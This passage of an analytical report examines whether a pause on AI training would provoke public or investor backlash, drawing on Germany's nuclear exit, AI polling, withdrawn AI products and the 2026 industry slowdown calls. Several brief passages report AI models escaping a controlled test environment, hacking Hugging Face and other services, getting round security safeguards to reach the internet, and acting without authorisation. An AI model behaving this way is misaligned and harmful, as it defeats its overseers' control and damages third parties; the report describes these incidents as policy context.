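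The exit was therefore very popular in years when, by the estimate of Deschenes's team, it was killing about a thousand people annually. Deschenes thinks that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident but can't trace an illness to a particular coal plant, and that the fear is strongest among Germans who remember Chernobyl. The second explanation fits the later polls badly, since support for the exit in April 2023 was highest, at 50 per cent, among people aged 18 to 34, who were all born after Chernobyl.

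Public opinion changed when Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 threatened the gas supply and pushed up energy prices. In an ARD poll after the invasion, 53 per cent of Germans said the remaining plants should stay open for now, according to DW's *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions* (2022). In early August, ARD's pollsters asked 1,313 people to choose between three policies. Fifteen per cent wanted to close the last reactors at the end of the year as planned, 41 per cent wanted to run them for a few more months, and 41 per cent wanted to use nuclear power in the long term. Even among Green supporters, 61 per cent favoured a few more months, according to World Nuclear News' *Wide public support for keeping German reactors online, say polls*.

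In 2022 Germans were judging the reactors as a source of energy during a shortage, though nobody had discovered that they were safer than people thought in 2011. Another pollster, Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, asked in its *Politbarometer Fragetexte August 2022* (2022) about running nuclear plants for longer and then about running coal plants for longer, both as ways to secure the energy supply.

Opposition to the exit lasted beyond that first winter. In a survey by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Merkel's party, 71 per cent supported the continued use of nuclear energy and 29 per cent wanted to end it, according to ANS's *German public supports nuclear power* (2023). In an ARD poll just before the final closures in April 2023, about a third of respondents thought the exit right, and Statista's *Opinion on nuclear energy phase out Germany* (2023) puts the share against it at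 almost 60 per cent. Only supporters of the Greens and the Social Democrats were in favour, according to Statista's *Opinion on nuclear power phase-out in Germany April 2023, by political affiliation* (2023).

### What the turn changed

In October 2022 the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, decided to keep the last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months, until mid-April 2023, to make up for lost Russian gas, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*.

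By then a longer extension was difficult in practice. The operators had planned for years to stop at the end of 2022 and had not ordered new fuel. In July the industry association KernD warned in *Weiterbetrieb von Kernkraftwerken* (2022) that the fuel already in the reactors could contribute only briefly after December. Politicians had discussed an extension for almost five months without signalling to the operators that they should buy more.

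The political will to reverse the exit was also missing. On 28 April, two weeks after the closures, the Bundestag voted 551 to 64 against a bill to undo it (Bundestag, 2023). The bill came from the far-right party AfD, whose proposals the other parties routinely reject, so the result exaggerates their agreement on nuclear power. But the public was not pressing very hard for a reversal. That month only 17 per cent of Germans named energy supply as one of the country's most important problems, according to Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTREND April 2023* (2023).

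Germany still has no working nuclear power plant in 2026, but the debate over nuclear power has revived. In March the AfD proposed a restart (Central News Agency, Taiwan, 2026). In June a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). A study published around the same time estimated that a return would take four years, but *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on news.de, argued that it would cost more than it was worth. Agora Energiewende notes that the electricity companies have also opposed reactivation, mainly for economic reasons.

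Building new reactors is no easier. n-tv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported that in September, specialists in the economy ministry apparently considered small modular reactors not yet ready for the market. Two months later, experts at the think tank R21 still called for nuclear power to play a larger part in Germany's electricity system, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026).

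### Why Japan could restart

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and also stopped them all, replacing most of their electricity with coal and gas. But its government left most of the reactors' licences in place. In 2012 it created a new regulator, which wrote stricter safety standards. A reactor could restart once it met those standards and the local authorities agreed. The first restarted in 2015. By early 2026 operators had restarted fifteen, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to the company that ran the Fukushima plant.

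Japan, where the accident happened, therefore restarted some of its reactors, while Germany closed all of its own. One reason is that Japan set a condition for lifting its halt, which engineers could work towards. Another is that Japan has no power lines to other countries and little fuel of its own, so idling the reactors immediately raised its import bills. Even so, fewer than a third of its original reactors were back in use fifteen years after the accident.

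### A backlash that came late

Germans turned against the restriction, as some opponents of an AI pause would predict, but only eleven years later, when a war made energy scarce and expensive. The economists estimated that deaths from air pollution were the largest cost, but these never changed public opinion. By the time people objected, Germany had closed 14 of its 17 reactors and the owners had made other plans, so a reversal that would have taken only a signature in the summer of 2011 would now have taken years.

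Even in August 2022, the backlash was milder than the headline figures suggest. Half of those who rejected the closing date wanted to keep the reactors running for only a few more months. They objected to the timing, and the polls give no sign that the backlash spread to safety rules in general.

An AI pause would be easier to reverse at first, because companies would keep their data centres and could resume training within weeks. Restarting would become harder if engineers found other jobs and chipmakers lost their orders. The losses from a pause might also stay hidden for as long as they did in Germany. If a foreign rival's progress or some other shock then made them obvious, the public might demand a restart that the industry could no longer provide quickly.

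## What the public says about slowing AI, and how users react to losing it

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and majorities have told pollsters they would support a pause. But no country has yet halted the training of AI models, so polls can show only how people feel about the idea of a slowdown. Support can also change, as it did in Germany, where people supported the nuclear exit for about a decade until an energy shortage changed their minds. The closest evidence of how people would behave comes from three occasions when a regulator, a company or a government suddenly took away AI products people were already using.

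### Unease about speed

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and would be larger for each party, so the Republican majority is less certain.

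In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although respondents were optimistic about scientific advances. A pause is hard to classify as slowing or stopping, because a six-month halt in training would stop one part of AI development for a while and slow the whole of it over several years. People who want to slow AI but not stop it might therefore support or oppose a pause depending on how it is described.

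The public was already uneasy before that autumn. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly". In May, 71 per cent told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These figures don't show a rise followed by a fall, because the pollsters offered different answer options. In the February survey, 16 per cent said they were not sure, and leaving them out would raise the "too quickly" share to 75 per cent. The polls also don't clearly show that AI company leaders' September call for a slowdown changed many minds.

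Worry has grown since 2023, though not on every measure. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 63 per cent of registered voters told Fox News in December 2025 they were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. But Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years before slipping from 31 to 27 per cent, still above its 2023 level.

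Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people are using AI more while their views of it worsen. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, and the share of these younger voters who were very worried had risen by 13 points in two years. Familiarity with AI has therefore not reassured the people who would lose most if their AI products were taken away.

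### Support for a named policy

A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to act. Fewer polls have asked about a pause by name. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling from 2023 in which about 60 per cent supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for. It also cites a YouGov poll from that year in which a smaller share, 43 per cent, were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, which worried many of the pause's sponsors.

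A survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) in October 2025 found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for such measures, and its question was easy to agree with, since few people will say they want a dangerous technology before anyone has shown that it is safe.

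The first proposed pause would have lasted half a year, while the second would end only when someone supplied a proof that, as Matthew Barnett argued, nobody knows how to provide. Support was similar for both, which suggests that people were responding to the general idea of a pause and had not thought much about when it would end.

Survey researchers can reduce the effect of people agreeing with such questions out of politeness. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked people both whether they supported government regulation to slow AI development and whether they opposed it. The researchers reversed the second answer and averaged it with the others, so a respondent who agreed with every statement scored lower than a consistent supporter. They asked separately about bans, including a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter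 than humans.

Even people who want a slowdown disagree about who should impose it. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent chose state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, less than a quarter trusted the Democrats and less than a quarter trusted the Republicans. Many of a pause's natural supporters might therefore distrust the government that announced it.

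### When the question includes a cost

The drawback of slowing AI that pollsters mention most often is that China could take the lead. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI development should be careful, to manage potential risks to the United States, or rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one.

The polling company Change Research put the trade-off more bluntly in April 2026, when it asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if the country might lose its lead to China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority did. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. A majority had given a similar answer in March 2025, when the stated drawback was that American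 companies would become less competitive. Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but they thought safety was more important.

Other surveys suggest why the threat of China persuades so few people. About four in ten Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll that a coalition of musicians, actors and writers commissioned.

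Many voters may also think they would lose little from a pause, because they expect AI to do more harm than good. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, 57 per cent thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

None of these polls shows how far support for a pause falls when people learn its downsides. To measure that, a pollster would need to ask one random group about a pause and another about the same pause with its downsides stated. Comparing separate polls doesn't work because their questions differ in other ways too. More people chose the "careful approach" in Fox's poll, which mentioned China, than supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll, which didn't, probably because being careful doesn't require anyone to stop anything.

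Two experiments come closer, although neither is about a pause. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among respondents shown no political statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. A fictitious statement promising that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs lowered this by only 2.6 points, whereas a pessimistic one about lost jobs raised it by 6.7. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports that telling some of 2,142 Americans about ways AI could help the environment also reduced support for regulation.

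Hearing about benefits therefore weakens support for rules, but the first experiment suggests that the effect is small. A campaign against a real pause would last much longer than a short survey statement and could describe specific losses. The California stem cell campaign succeeded by talking about named diseases, and the CBS News poll suggests that Americans are already hopeful about what AI could do for science. None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a pause that delayed a cancer drug or reduced the value of their pension.

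### Other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment on the choice between safety and innovation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they promoted innovation or safety, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers work out how much each feature influenced people's choices.

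People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. But Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, so they seem to want rules but not to give up innovation for them.

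Their enthusiasm for AI may explain this. In an Edelman survey reported in Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025), 54 per cent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, against 17 per cent in the United States. Chinese respondents in the seven-country experiment also preferred national to international rules, while Americans had no clear preference. An international pause would need both countries, whose citizens were the least interested in international regulation.

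The experiment also found that left-wing and right-wing respondents wanted similar kinds of rules. Their preferences depended more on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear energy, where opinion about regulation has shifted sharply after dramatic events. If they are right, support for a slowdown could rise quickly after an AI disaster but fade during a long pause without one.

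### How firm these views are

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their opinions. They offered respondents a choice of three petitions about AI and automation, and almost 43 per cent said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they could follow a link to Change.org and sign it, but only about 3 per cent did. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose a balanced petition calling for both promoting the technology and protecting workers, and 36 per cent chose the pessimistic one.

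Many people also knew little about the subject. Asked how large language models such as ChatGPT work, only 24 per cent correctly chose prediction over fixed rules or an imitation of the human brain. The political statements moved people away from their existing views, with optimists responding more to the gloomy statement and pessimists to the cheerful one. People who came to favour a pause could turn against it just as easily.

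A low signature rate doesn't prove indifference, since 3 per cent of American adults would be millions of people. The survey also took place in late 2024, and by the American midterm elections two years later AI had become a campaign issue. Some of the stronger feelings concern local effects. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, including 31 per cent who strongly opposed them. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, the most common choices were milder: "cautious", at 54 per cent, and "concerned", at 47.

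Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg centre finds it striking that AI has not divided the parties as most other issues have. He says the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". The AP-NORC poll does show a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, but majorities of both think AI is moving too fast. Opinion on stem cells was unrelated to party at first and became a party issue after candidates took sides in 2004. If one party adopted a pause and the other campaigned against it, the present majority might disappear.

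### Warnings of extinction

Surveys hardly test whether a false alarm about human extinction would make the public ignore more modest advice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose median estimate, before the speakers began, was a 40 to 60 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer among AI researchers to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. Responses from an audience that was already so alarmed can't show whether doubtful listeners would lose respect for the speaker.

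Some indirect evidence suggests that such warnings do not sound absurd to the public. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, but he also brought up the *Terminator* films and said that people relate to them. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump called the company leaders' concerns "a hoax" in mid-September 2026. Two weeks later, 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. Many of them would have disapproved anyway, so the figure doesn't show whose view of the warnings the public accepted, but dismissing the warnings had not made him popular on the issue.

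A speaker's motives may matter more than how frightening the warning is. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's chief executive of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. This criticism would not work against a scientist with no shares in an AI company. Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey also preferred that scientific organisations and government regulators, rather than technology companies, make decisions about advanced AI. The leaders of AI companies therefore have less trust to lose, and a false alarm from them might damage independent scientists less than one from the scientists themselves.

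### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

The complaints recorded in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) came from software developers. One called ChatGPT "an essential part" of developers' daily routine, and others feared that Italian businesses would fall behind. Many users got round the block. Guides to doing so appeared online, and in an earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise in Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and in use of the anonymous browsing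 network Tor.

In that earlier paper, the economists also compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 per cent less likely to release a finished version of their software. Their release rate then recovered. But releases were rare, and the economists found no significant fall in other kinds of work or among programmers who listed no organisation.

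They replaced this paper in 2024 with a study of more than 36,000 users, which reached a different conclusion. Over the first four working days, experienced programmers produced about as much as before, with small declines in routine jobs such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did more and better work. Their chance of recording any output rose by about 10 per cent in the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot.

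*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal and found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Output fell most among beginners, the opposite of the four-day study's finding.

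The longer study is a better guide to the effects of a lasting restriction, because software takes weeks to write and a few days of data show little. But a loss of 6.4 per cent is modest, and an individual may find it hard to notice. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so we can't tell from the ban what they would do without any AI.

The ban ended because OpenAI's response to the privacy concerns satisfied the regulator, not because of the complaints. The episode also did not visibly discredit regulation. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed Italians about eighteen months later, they found high demand for political intervention on AI, as they did in Germany and the United States. The question was about jobs, not privacy, but a lasting backlash against restrictions on AI would probably have affected the answers.

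### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI caused a much louder protest in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT without a notice period. The older models disappeared from a person's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived (Willison, 2025).

Users complained on Reddit and then filled a public question-and-answer session there with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring the model back for paying users. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August it was again available to them by default, and that he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

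*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest against GPT-4o's removal, found two main reasons for it. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and felt less productive without it. Others had come to regard it as a companion and grieved for it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. These private complaints became a movement because OpenAI had taken the choice away, and many protesters argued about fairness and their right to choose their own tools.

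A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. The largest group, 15.3 per cent, concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another 14.9 per cent were about people's experiences with the model, and 9.7 per cent discussed users' rights and how AI should be governed. Users were angry at a company, but some had begun to treat a model's withdrawal as a political question.

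The reprieve lasted about six months. Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February. Fortune (2026) reported that viewers sent thousands of messages about the model during a live podcast with Altman, who did not mention the retirement directly but said that people's relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's concern that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, a regulator withdrawing an unsafe but affectionate chatbot could face opposition from the people it was trying to protect.

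### Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an export control directive. It applied even to foreigners inside the United States and, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all users late that evening to make sure it complied, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and it used export law because the country had no law on AI safety.

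This time businesses complained. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where companies hoped to use such models to find and fix software weaknesses. Nachez's *Anthropic forced to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic apologised to its customers and objected that the precedent could freeze the release of any new model.

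The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access began to return the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). As in Italy, the supplier satisfied the government, and there is little sign that customers' complaints forced the decision.

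The withdrawal of GPT-4o was the only case that produced a mass protest, and the only one in which users got what they wanted. OpenAI depended on the protesters' subscriptions and could restore the model at any time, whereas a government has no subscribers to lose and can wait for a company to meet its conditions. There was no obvious backlash against safety rules after the June suspension. Three months later, most Americans still wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and a Utah teacher in the AP-NORC poll complained that Trump was letting companies do whatever they wanted.

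### Halting new models and withdrawing old ones

A halt in training would leave people with the models they already use, so it would not cause the kind of loss that led users to protest over GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model because it had trained a replacement. If governments had stopped the company from training GPT-5, people who loved GPT-4o would probably have kept it for longer. Programmers would also keep their coding assistants, so a training pause would not cause a loss like the 6.4 per cent estimated in Italy.

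The June suspension is a closer comparison because Anthropic had just released the models. Its customers wanted the newest system so they could defend themselves against attackers who might soon have something similar. Cybersecurity companies could make the same complaint about a model that a pause had prevented, especially if foreign or criminal groups kept improving their own. These companies are also better organised than the people who wrote to OpenAI about losing a friend.

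In a long pause, the difference between halting new development and withdrawing existing AI would be less clear. If the number of users kept growing while a government also restricted new data centres, companies might have to raise prices or limit how much each person could use, and they might retire expensive older models. People would then lose something they had, and could reasonably blame the pause.

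Evading a training halt would also take different means. An Italian with a virtual private network could be using ChatGPT again within minutes, whereas training a frontier model takes a large data centre that is hard to hide. Ordinary users would have no way round a halt, and less reason to look for one. AI companies would have a reason to evade it, and they might move their training abroad.

### Questions pollsters have not asked

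Nobody can measure how people judge a training pause until one happens, but pollsters could test parts of the backlash prediction now. They could tell half of respondents about a pause that scientists recommended and that ended without any disaster, then ask all respondents whether they would trust those scientists' advice about compulsory testing. The difference between the two groups would show whether discredit spreads from a pause to other safety measures, which is the step in the argument with the least evidence. A similar experiment could compare trust in speakers who warn of extinction with trust in those who warn of cyberattacks or lost jobs.

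Measuring a real backlash would require interviewing the same people before anyone announced a pause and again after it. This is practical at least over a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults about AI in February and March 2026 and reached 93 per cent of them again in June and July.

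## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the reaction of investors

Investors had their first chance to react to a slowdown in AI in the second half of 2026, when leading companies delayed some of their own training and called for the whole industry to slow down. Chipmakers' shares fell after the most prominent of these calls, but investors kept putting money into AI, and two months later Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. The continued investment is only slight evidence against the prediction of an AI winter, because the companies kept developing AI throughout.

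### OpenAI's two-week halt

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then found that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its safety policy committed OpenAI to pausing development in that case, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

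OpenAI gave the details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the statement. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring systems used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitored, and they would continue to use computing power after the halt ended.

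OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons, but its customers would hardly have noticed the halt. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the halt would delay only later ones. Some people online suspected that AI companies might start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders had no way to check the reason a company gave.

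Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI. Days earlier, it had said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February, it had dropped a commitment to stop training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

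### Amodei's three steps

That summer more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States to help slow the technology's growth. The AI Daily Brief lists press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on 11 September.

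Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, a Saturday. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He also thought the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the models had been more capable. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei proposed three steps:

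1. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
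3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complied.

None of these steps requires a halt, and Amodei has consistently rejected one. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and companies can build it safely. But in his November essay he also called for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would amount to a pause for any company that could not make those improvements.

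Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, quickly supported Amodei. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work and monitoring have significant costs. OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of its money from AI chips, opposed a coordinated slowdown. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026), another Yicai article, reports that Huang praised a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the danger, but said the panic had created a false choice between rapid innovation and safety. The week before, Huang had predicted that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next major use, since companies would need AI to defend themselves against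 AI.

### The market on 14 September

Investors could first respond on Monday 14 September. The figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in this table are from that morning, and the rest are closing figures.

| Company or index | Change |
|---|---|
| ASML (chipmaking machines) | −7.3% |
| Micron (memory chips) | −5.3% |
| Broadcom (chips) | −4.8% |
| AMD (chips) | −4.4% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −3.4% |
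| Amazon | −1.6% |
| Meta | +1.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |

Nvidia lost $176.6 billion in market value in one day. Some European suppliers did much worse, with Soitec and Aixtron each falling more than 11 per cent. The S&P 500's communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, closed 2.8 per cent higher, so those two companies probably kept their gains.

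Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own, so their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which greatly increased its cash flow because it kept using the ones it had. Nvidia would suffer in a slowdown because its revenue comes from its customers' spending on data centres.

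Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending was in danger. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he argued, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. China was not slowing down, and the Chinese AI company Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend. If Ives is right, Meta had a commercial reason to welcome a slowdown by its rivals but to oppose a coordinated one that also restricted Meta.

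Investors had other worries that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel in the morning as the Houthis stepped up attacks in the Middle East, and closed at $105.68 after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline. Interest rates on US government debt rose to 5 per cent for ten-year bonds and 5.38 per cent for thirty-year bonds. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday at 88 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

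Expensive oil and higher interest rates hurt most companies, so they may account for much of the small fall in the indices. But they don't explain well why chipmakers fell while some of their biggest customers rose. That difference is the best evidence that investors took the slowdown seriously.

Nvidia's market value had also started to fall before Amodei's essay. It fell from $5.55 trillion on 4 September to $5.08 trillion on 14 September, and more than 60 per cent of that loss came before the last day. On 27 August, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its halt, Nvidia had gained $441.5 billion because it forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for its 2028 financial year. The loss on 14 September was less than half that gain.

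### Where the money went next

The companies that buy chips did not visibly change their plans. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, or as much as $740 billion together. The companies had probably signed many of these contracts before September, so the totals don't show how they would respond to a slowdown they expected to last.

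OpenAI postponed its stock market listing to 2027. Xinhua links the delay to the safety debate, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its revenue rose by 18 per cent to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the second quarter. According to 刘, some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up.

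In September, OpenAI also put off training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but its unauthorised behaviour worried OpenAI's researchers, and the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

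Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the offering raised about $81 billion. The company had told investors in its prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to protect the model from theft, and that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). People who bought the shares therefore accepted at least a short delay, which is better evidence of their attitude than one day's trading.

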